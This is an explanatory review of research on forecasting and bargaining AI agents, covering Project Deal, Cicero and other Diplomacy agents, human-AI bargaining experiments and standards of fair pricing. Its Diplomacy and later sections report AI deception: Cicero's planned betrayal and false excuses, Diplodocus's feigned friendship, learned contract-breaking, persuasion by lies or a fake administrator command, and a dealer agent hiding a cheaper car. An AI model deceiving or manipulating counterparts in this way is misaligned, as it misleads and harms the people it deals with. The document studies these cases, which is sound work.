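Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to everyday life because the agents traded real belongings for real people. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without human involvement.

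The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody knew which market it was until they had answered a survey.

In sales of the same item across the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. The price estimates use only completed deals, and Anthropic points out that they could be too high if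 Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

Project Deal provides evidence about stronger and weaker models, but little about prediction. Anthropic didn't give any agent a forecast of its counterpart's behavior or measure how well the agents understood each other. Opus may have read the other side better, argued better, chosen better asking prices or made fewer mistakes. Both sides were AI agents, so the experiment can't show what happens when Opus bargains with a person directly.

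The survey asked people to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was the midpoint and a rating near either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out.

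That conclusion is plausible, though the survey made the difference hard to spot. People compared whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who gets a bike in one market and a box of books in another has larger differences to weigh than two or three dollars. An average near 4 on this scale can also hide disagreement, because ratings of 2 and 6 average to 4. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money their employer had given them, so they may not have looked hard for unfairness.

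Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and others asked them to be nice. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the rest of the difference could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be chance. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect the results. Instructions to exploit the buyer's preferences didn't help sellers in the car experiment either, but training with a reward for surplus more than tripled a buyer's share.

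## Prediction, promises and deception in the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players have to predict and negotiate with each other at the same time, and AI researchers have worked on it since the 1980s. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War, and a player wins by holding a majority of the regions on the map called supply centres. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same moment. Players need allies because a unit can help another player's unit overcome resistance, but promises are not binding and allies are still competing with each other to win.

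### How Cicero forecast and negotiated

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the full game, including negotiating in ordinary English. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The team trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games between people.

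In each turn, Cicero began by forecasting every other player's moves. A model trained to imitate people read the board and the conversation and gave a probability for each possible set of orders. Imitation alone was unreliable, because such a model can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. Cicero therefore assumed that players also look after their own interests, and predicted that each player i would choose the strategy πᵢ that maximises

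u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term, u, is the player's expected result if the others follow the strategies π₋ᵢ. The term τᵢ is the imitation model's forecast for the player. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ departs from that forecast, and is zero if the two are identical. The weight λ sets the penalty for that departure. As λ increases, Cicero's predictions shift from the strategy with the best expected result towards how people usually play in that position.

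Suppose a neighbour has promised to withdraw. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that they will withdraw and a 20% chance that they will attack, and attacking would raise their expected result by 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of each move by e^(value/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The forecast chance of an attack is then 22% if λ is 1, 40% if λ is 0.1, and 97% if λ is 0.02. Cicero used this calculation instead of a separate lie detector. A promise changed the imitation model's forecast, and the value term adjusted that forecast for the gain from breaking it.

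The players' best strategies depend on one another, so the algorithm repeated this calculation, averaging as it went. It did this for Cicero and one other player at a time, because nobody else could see their conversation. Cicero then chose its own orders by nearly the same rule, but with a very small λ of 0.003, so it could depart more freely from the way humans usually play when that was weak.

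The values came from games that Cicero's software played against itself, again with a penalty for straying from human play. An earlier agent trained without that penalty was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it had learned conventions that human allies didn't share.

Once it had a plan, Cicero paired its intended move with whichever of the listener's likely moves was best for Cicero, and its language model wrote a message to fit the pair. For example, if Cicero was playing Austria and planned to enter Bohemia with Italy's help, it would ask Italy for that support and point out that both countries would grow. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% of messages from a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

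Finally, several filters screened the messages. One group caught nonsense, and another filter removed messages that didn't fit the intended move. A third recalculated everybody's likely moves after each candidate message and blocked any that would make Cicero's plan less valuable. Few studies of prediction have tested forecasts of what a message would cause. In 127 situations, experts compared messages that passed this third filter with messages it blocked, and 62% of the time they preferred the ones that passed, which is only a little better than chance.

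Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, playing France, it offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and pulled back. When England replied with hostility, it estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences. When England demanded that Cicero also give up two territories, it withdrew a fleet but kept its armies in place.

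Meta entered Cicero in an online league from August to October 2022 without telling its opponents which games included an AI. Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents scored 12.4%. In a game of seven equally skilled players, each would average about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Negotiations lasted only five minutes per turn, which probably made its mistakes harder to notice.

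### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player. According to *It never “intentionally” lies*, Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". On this account, Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but those plans could change if it later found a better move.

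*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that mislead people, disputes this with transcripts from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. It had planned the betrayal before making the promise, so a change of mind can't explain it. In another game, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

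The North Sea case is the most serious of these. Cicero's design allowed it, because messages were tied to its real plan only for the current turn. For later turns, the intended moves came from a model that imitated people, so a promise of future help was not firmly tied to what Cicero would do. The girlfriend excuse is more likely to be imitation of human chat. But the survey defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so a system can deceive whether or not it has beliefs or goals. The transcripts are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often Cicero misled other players.

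In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a subtler habit. When Cicero planned to attack someone, its candidate messages were honest about the plan, so the value filter rejected all of them and Cicero went silent. If it was still working with that player in the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from people, who often give the same excuse after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. Cicero rarely stated a false plan, but whether it told a player the truth depended on how it predicted they would react.

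Deception in Diplomacy doesn't need words either. Meta's Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk. Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus took one of his home centres, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical use and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

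### Persuasion or tactics?

If Cicero mostly told the truth and still won, it may have been a good persuader, or it may just have moved its pieces well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations in 24 games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Unlike the league players, these people knew they were facing a bot. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they believed each one they received. The games produced 27,665 messages.

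Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Winning 20 by luck alone would still be unlikely. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did when playing each of the seven powers. As Austria it averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0, while as Italy the two were nearly level.

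The researchers measured persuasion by counting how often a player made a suggested move that the player hadn't planned before the talks. They measured broken promises with software that extracts the moves a player commits to in a message and compares them with the orders that player submits.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
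| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when talking to other people. However, most players could tell which opponents were bots by the end of a game, and they may have resisted Cicero's suggestions because it was a machine. The league players who didn't know about Cicero might have been easier to persuade.

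The broken-commitment figures favour Cicero but are not very reliable. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 broken commitments. The software detected 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. It can't detect a false promise of alliance that mentions no particular move, or count silence.

Players nevertheless suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also lied to it more, marking about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies and 2% of those to other people. Their suspicions of each other were mostly wrong, and they spotted only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people sent other people.

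The best evidence on tactics comes from 180 more games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, in which every player was a copy of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent either normal English messages, only the parts of those messages that concerned moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message was worth 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more supply centres.

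So Cicero probably won mainly through tactics, but those tactics included forecasting, since it chose every order as a reply to what it expected the other players to do. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of forecasting from that of Cicero's skill at judging positions. It also doesn't measure how much talk helps against people, who may give away more in conversation than a copy of Cicero does.

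### Contracts, cheats and sanctions

Agents that can forecast one another have another use for talk, which is to agree on what each will do. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied this at DeepMind with games played entirely by programs. Their agents didn't use English. They made contracts, each of which restricted what two players could do in the next turn, under one of two protocols:

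- **Mutual Proposal.** The only contract on offer is peace, meaning that neither player attacks the other's units or supply centres. It takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each player may offer every other player one contract that specifies all the moves of both. Each then picks a single contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal if they pick the same one.

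A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, so the agents sampled possible moves and simulated what would follow with and without a deal. An agent proposed a peace contract if it estimated that the contract would raise its own chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, it ranked contracts by the product of both sides' gains over having no deal, as in the Nash bargaining solution. To estimate how each side would do without a deal, the agent had to account for the contracts that side could make with other players.

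Under Propose-Choose, agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't. They won up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated cheat, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for its own best reply, whether or not the contract allowed it. The agreement made the honest partner easier to predict, and the Conditional Deviator used this to win two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

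The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further contracts with anyone who had cheated them, which removed much or all of the cheats' advantage. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, went further and tried to make the cheat lose. They chose the moves that maximised

(own chance of winning) − α × (cheat's chance of winning)

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the cheat 30%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. The first scores −10 points and the second +3, so the agent gives up two points of its own chance to take 15 from the cheat. When most players at the table did this, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

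But an agent can also learn when to break its contracts. The researchers built a Learned Deviator that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a betrayal was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. They tuned both thresholds over many thousands of games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than the others. Under Mutual Proposal, it won 53% of the games in which it cheated. Those games lasted about 101 turns, and it cheated on average in turn 82.

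The Conditional Deviator looked only one turn ahead, so it did not account for later punishment. The Learned Deviator became almost entirely truthful because its training made it take retaliation into account. Better forecasting can therefore support honesty, as long as the forecast reaches far enough ahead and cheating is punished. The norm of honesty is also somewhat fragile. Punishing a cheat puts the punisher at a disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues found that Sanctioning Agents had some incentive to stop punishing or to start cheating themselves.

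### Later agents

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. They were about level when negotiation was allowed, but o3 was clearly ahead when it wasn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory, although they didn't directly test whether negotiation changed the gap.

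They also tested methods of persuasion. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change that, using a method the researchers assigned. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasons or appeals to fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. The listeners were all copies of Mistral-Small, another small model, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models, let alone for people.

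Language models still seem weak at tactics. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with an agent that builds up a store of reusable skills. In its example game, GPT-5.4 spread its forces over three fronts and stayed at five supply centres for 13 consecutive phases, while the other agent repeated one naval manoeuvre and grew to six. This is a single comparison, and stronger models have come out since. Performance also depends heavily on the prompt. Duffy and colleagues raised Devstral's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten just by rewriting the instructions to discourage passive play.

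Other work tries to predict loyalty and lies. Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026), in *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, built agents that model each player and use the model to predict that player's intentions when they join or desert a coalition. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector for deceptive offers. In one example, Russia offers to pull its units back if Austria leaves Serbia. CTRL-D flags the offer as a lie, while a language model used for comparison misses it. A tool like this could help the predicted side, since people caught few lies on their own.

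### From seven players to two

Cicero's method of predicting people would suit a car sale quite well, because a buyer's reply also depends on both self-interest and human habits, such as refusing a lopsided offer. The balance between the two would have to be estimated from sales records, since it may differ between car buyers and Diplomacy players.

The value filter would also carry over to a car sale, where it is more worrying. Suppose a similar car is due to arrive on Monday at a lower price. A dealer's agent with Cicero's filter could predict that the buyer would wait if they knew, and so never mention it. Whether a seller has a duty to mention it is a separate question. Every sentence the agent wrote could still be true, so checking its statements for lies wouldn't reveal the omission.

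Broken promises matter less in a sale, because the law normally enforces the agreed price and delivery date. The bigger worry is lies about things the other side can't check, such as whether an offer is final or another buyer is interested. Two-sided games give no reason to think that models would avoid such lies. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models anticipated their rival's actions and signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow.

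War games exaggerate the conflict in bargaining, however, because a player can win by refusing every offer, while a car dealer who did so would sell nothing. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models fought one-on-one and accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. Peace gave each side one point and victory gave three, so a model that expected to win had good reason to refuse.

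Sanctions are the hardest part to transfer. The Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts because, for most of the game, six other players could punish it. It cheated once they no longer could. A person who buys one car from a dealer and doesn't return for years can't punish the dealer in later deals. The buyer can leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, but only after discovering that the agent misled them, and the people in Wongkamjan's games caught five of 45 lies.

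## How people bargain with an AI

People who played Diplomacy against Cicero suspected it of lying more often than they suspected each other, and they lied to it more. A car buyer who learns that a program is writing the dealer's messages may also bargain differently. Experiments can show whether people get worse terms from an AI than from a person, whether they notice, and whether they behave differently once they know which one they are bargaining with. Few experiments show more than one of these things.

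### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. The first player proposed a split, the second could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final proposal. Each refusal cut the value of the points to 60% of their previous value for the first player and 40% for the second.

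If both players care only about money, the first can claim all 100 points in the last stage. Those points are worth 60 to the first player one stage earlier, so the second player has to offer 60 and can keep 40. Those 40 are worth 16 to the second player at the start, so the first player should open by offering 16.

A third of the participants played against each other. Another third played against GPT-5.4 and knew it. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could go to a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what the AI had earned in a game with someone else instead of their own earnings.

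| | Against a person | Against the AI | Against the AI, whose earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| People's average points when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average points when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

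People offered the AI less than they offered each other, though still far more than 16. The average offer was no higher when the AI's points could go to a person, but people refused fewer low offers. They refused 3 of 126, compared with 18 of 129 when the points went to nobody.

Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing an unfair offer feels different when it could cost another person money. This is plausible, but the 18 refusals came from at most 26 people, and a few stubborn participants could account for most of them. The instructions also mentioned only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, without spelling out that a refusal could hurt somebody else. Anyone who thought this meant the AI they were facing would have had a selfish reason to accept, although most participants reported understanding the rule.

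On average across both roles, people earned about 46 points against the AI and 45 against each other, so they did not get worse terms overall. GPT-5.4 did little to find out what people would accept. It opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 rounds and had no memory of earlier rounds. People accepted 98% of such offers, so an agent with a good forecast would probably try offering less.

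People who faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced a person, and fewer reported retaliating against unfair offers. In the last five rounds, they were also more likely to accept a low offer from the AI than from a person. A buyer's resentment may therefore protect them less against an AI. However, Fu and colleagues cite two studies that conflict with this. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. In work by Erlei and colleagues (2022), many people preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money.

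### The cost of an AI label

GPT-5.4 differed from the human players both in its label and in how it played. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the label. Its 2,234 participants, all people, bargained online in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label.

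In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned £0.73 per round on average and those labelled "Human" earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. When people labelled "Human" faced one opponent with each label, their first proposal gave the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Being left out of deals explained only 29% of the gap in earnings. The rest came from "AI" players getting smaller shares in the deals they joined, and a gap remained even when all three players agreed to the deal. The gap in earnings didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

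In half of the conditions, the instructions said the AI players were acting for a person. The gap was £0.15 in those conditions and £0.16 when the AI was described as acting for itself. The data give little reason to expect an effect of the description, though they can't rule out a modest one.

In both experiments, people made lower offers to an AI, and they offered little more when a human received the AI's gains. A car buyer who knows that the dealer uses an AI may therefore open lower, which would help the buyer. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain for them could lose out for the same reason. The experiments can't show whether people offer less because they care less about an AI or because they expect it to accept less. If they expect it to accept less, an AI known for rejecting low offers could change that expectation.

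### Worse terms and lower satisfaction

The dealer could also instruct its agent to bargain hard. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which people played a supplier and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. A chatbot with competitive instructions got a bigger discount, better payment terms and a quicker deal than one with collaborative instructions.

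The suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot trusted it less, were less satisfied with the outcome and were less keen to deal with it again. They also copied its manner, using more insistent and intimidating language. These suppliers got worse terms and were unhappier, whereas people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal rated their deals as just as fair. A pushy tone is easier to notice than a loss of two or three dollars, so the suppliers may have been reacting mostly to the tone. If so, a polite agent that extracted the same discount might not have bothered them.

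Other work on supply chains suggests that how the two sides communicate can affect the price. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models playing suppliers. Most results resembled those between two people, but the models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

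Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) write in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence is mixed on whether people treat AI and human negotiators alike. They also review a study by Kirshner and colleagues (2026) in which language models negotiating autonomously behaved much like people but were more likely to reach a deal. In a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming value. Vaccaro and Curhan propose giving an AI a fixed level of warmth and dominance and comparing how people and other AIs respond to it, which would help show whether results like these carry over to human counterparts.

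### How people and models make concessions

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded negotiations between people with negotiations between copies of the same language model. Both sets of negotiations were over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the surplus evenly.

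People's median price was exactly $230,000, with or without conversation. With conversation, the four models' medians were $225,000, $225,000, $226,300 and $228,500. The models playing buyers started at $225,000, which was the best price a buyer could get, although Shah and colleagues criticise them for it. The models' weakness was in selling, where three of them often revealed their lowest acceptable price early.

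To describe how each side moved, the researchers fitted its offers to a curve:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve starts flat, becomes steep and flattens again. The middle of the offers is d, the total movement is twice b, a sets how quickly the offers change, and c sets when. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns, so a negotiation of T turns has a rigidity index of

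1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

An index near 1 means that a party made its concessions in one short burst, and an index near 0 means that it conceded steadily throughout. Human sellers scored 0.72 over about 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within roughly a turn and a half. Human buyers scored 0.64. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, so it conceded steadily. These scores are only a rough guide, because the curve behind them has four adjustable numbers and can fit five or six turns too easily. If the pattern is right, a dealer's agent that treats a run of unchanged offers as the buyer's limit could easily be wrong, because the buyer may be about to concede.

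The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, all now old. GPT-5.4 tended to offer 40 points, which suggests that newer models can be inflexible too, at least without special instructions.

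*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a type of agent that forecasts. Groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. The 216 people played only with other people, and each kind of AI played only with its own kind. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%.

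People and GPT-4o reached similar results in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused these trades. GPT-4o offered trades that gained it little or even lost it money, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

The forecasting agents chose trades the way the dealer's agent chooses a price, by weighing the gain against the chance of acceptance. They also learned from every reply. If a player refused to give five green chips, worth 50 cents each, for five blue ones, the agents concluded that a blue chip was worth no more than 50 cents to that player. The agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain, depending on the number of colours.

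But those agents assumed that everyone accepts any trade that leaves them better off, which was true of their copies. A person might refuse such a trade because it looks greedy, and the agent would then underestimate how much the chips were worth to that person. Qian and colleagues see no reason to think this approach would work as well in real negotiations, especially where trust matters.

### Reading and revealing priorities

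An agent can also try to work out a person's priorities during the conversation. In *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, Johnson and Gratch (2020) had people negotiate a job offer with a program that played the HR manager. They analysed 232 participants, who had seven minutes to agree on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation.

Each extra level of bonus gave the employee 3 points and took 1 from the manager, while each extra level of vacation gave the employee 1 point and took 3 from the manager. If the employee gave up a level of vacation for a level of bonus, each side gained 2 points. Salary and stock options offered no such trade, because whatever one side gained the other lost.

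The experiment separately varied how the program inferred people's priorities and whether it revealed its own. Some versions used only people's direct statements, such as a preference for bonuses over vacation, while others also used the pattern of their offers. Depending on the version, the program chose offers that either concealed its own priorities or made them clear.

Reading people's offers let the program rank their priorities more accurately, but had no overall effect on the two sides' combined points. It raised the combined points when the program's own offers concealed its priorities and, if anything, lowered them when those offers revealed its priorities. The program also didn't take a larger share for itself, which is not surprising because its designers had made it seek efficient and roughly fair deals. A dealer's agent with the same information could have a different aim.

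Revealing priorities made more difference. The combined score rose from 102.3 to 106.2, and people's own score from 36.3 to 40.8. The program's score did not change significantly. An offer that reveals priorities concedes on the issues that matter least to the side making it, so it may already contain a good trade, and the other side can benefit without understanding why.

Johnson and Gratch report that these offers made people worse at ranking the program's priorities. However, the paper gives p = .002 for this result, while its F value of 1.458 corresponds to a p of about .23. The finding that revealing offers led to better deals doesn't depend on this result.

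People were not always more satisfied with better deals. Those whose offers the program ignored got their best deals when it revealed its priorities, but their satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7, compared with 5.65 when it concealed them. People also found the revealing offers less realistic. They didn't notice when the program understood them better. Their ratings of how far the manager had taken their interests into account did not differ between versions.

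### Being told about a prediction

No known experiment has had people haggle with an AI after learning that it could predict their next move, or had an agent use such a prediction about a person to haggle with them. ZipRecruiter based its prices on forecasts about each firm, but the firms could only accept or decline. Johnson and Gratch's program modelled each person during a live negotiation, but it estimated their priorities, used those estimates to seek fair deals, and didn't tell people what it had inferred.

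The closest evidence on telling people that an AI has predicted their choice comes from an experiment without bargaining. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The AI had supposedly made its prediction already, so whatever it had predicted, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

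In the first study, 41% of people left the dollar behind, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined what was in Box B. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. None of the studies used a real prediction, so everyone who left the dollar behind lost it and gained nothing in return.

Those people may have reasoned that if they took only Box B, the AI would have foreseen it and filled the box. A car buyer could reason the same way about holding out, which was the better choice in the haggling game based on Chicken if the forecast was right more than 60% of the time. Participants in the second study guessed that the AI was right about 62% of the time, although they had no information about its accuracy. That would be just high enough to justify holding out, but too low to justify taking only Box B. Even for somebody who treats their own choice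 as evidence of the prediction, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 on average at 62% accuracy, while taking both boxes is worth $2.14.

Experience only partly corrected this. In another study, people made the choice five times and saw the result each time. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31% of them still took only Box B.

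Buyers might respond to a forecast by holding out, or they might defer to it. Fu and colleagues describe experiments with imagined purchases in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds.

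## When using a forecast is unfair

A buyer who defers to an algorithm may pay $9,000 for the used car without feeling cheated, and people with weaker agents in Project Deal rated their deals just as fair as other people rated theirs. How the parties feel about a deal therefore isn't enough to determine whether it was fair. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed other standards, and four of them lead to different conclusions about the same sale.

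Suppose, as before, that the dealer would accept as little as $6,000 and the buyer would pay up to $9,000. Comparable cars sell for about $8,000 in the next city, but the buyer's old car has just broken down and the buyer can't get there this week. The dealer's agent doesn't lie to the buyer or pressure them. It forecasts the buyer's limit from records the buyer can't see, then names one of three prices.

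| Standard | $7,500 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair division (equal split) | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Fair procedure | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Fair access to information | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Non-exploitation | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

### Four standards

Fair division concerns only how the parties split the surplus. At $7,500 each gains $1,500, at $8,000 the dealer gains twice as much as the buyer, and at $9,000 the buyer gains nothing. Nash's solution is one rule for dividing the surplus. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed another, because under Nash's rule a party can end up worse off when the available agreements change in its favour. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

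Both rules pick $7,500 if money is a fair measure of what each side gains. Suppose instead that the buyer cares most about the first few hundred dollars, so that their satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain. A gain of $750 is then worth half as much to them as a gain of $3,000. Nash's rule now maximises

(p − 6,000) × √(9,000 − p)

and the price rises to $8,000. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives about $7,854, and an equal split of the money stays at $7,500. Nash's rule charges this buyer more because they are so keen to gain something. That may be a good prediction of how the haggling would go, but it is hard to accept as fairness, since people short of money are often in exactly this position.

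To offer an equal split, the agent has to know the buyer's limit, and buyers with different limits pay different prices. A buyer with a limit of $7,000, for example, would pay $6,500 for the same car. Anyone who equates fairness with an equal split therefore has to accept personalised prices and the forecasts used to set them.

A procedure is fair if nobody lies or applies pressure and either side can walk away. The agent meets these conditions even at $9,000, because the buyer is in a hurry over a broken car and the dealer didn't cause the breakdown. By the same standard, $7,500 would be unfair if the agent had reached it by inventing a rival buyer. The standard is fairly easy to apply, but it allows an agent to forecast a person's limit to the dollar and charge it.

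Fair access means that each side had a reasonable chance of finding out what the other knew. *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* discusses a version of this idea by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who imagines people choosing the rules of contract law before they know which side of a deal they will be on. They would require a party to reveal a deep secret, one the other side doesn't suspect exists. They would let a party keep a shallow secret, one the other side knows exists, unless the two sides have very unequal chances of discovering it. If the buyer has no idea that the agent makes forecasts, the secret is deep. Once the buyer knows, the secret is shallow, but the chances are still very unequal because the buyer can't get at the records or the model. All three prices therefore fail this test, though a buyer who paid $7,500 has more reason to complain about how the price was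 set than about the amount.

Wertheimer (1996), in *Exploitation*, asked how a deal can benefit both sides and still wrong one of them. In one well-known case, the master of a ship in distress agreed to pay £1,000 to a tug whose master would not otherwise throw a rope. An English court cut the payment to £200. The rescue was presumably worth far more to the ship's side than £1,000 was to the tug's, so the wrong can't have been that the tug's side gained more.

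Wertheimer's benchmark is the price that informed buyers and sellers, under no special pressure, would reach in a competitive market. For the car, that is about $8,000. The dealer can fairly charge this much even though it keeps two-thirds of the surplus. At $9,000 the dealer exploits the buyer, because it gets the extra $1,000 only because a breakdown left the buyer unable to shop around. A price of $8,900 would still be exploitative, even though the buyer would be $100 better off than with no deal.

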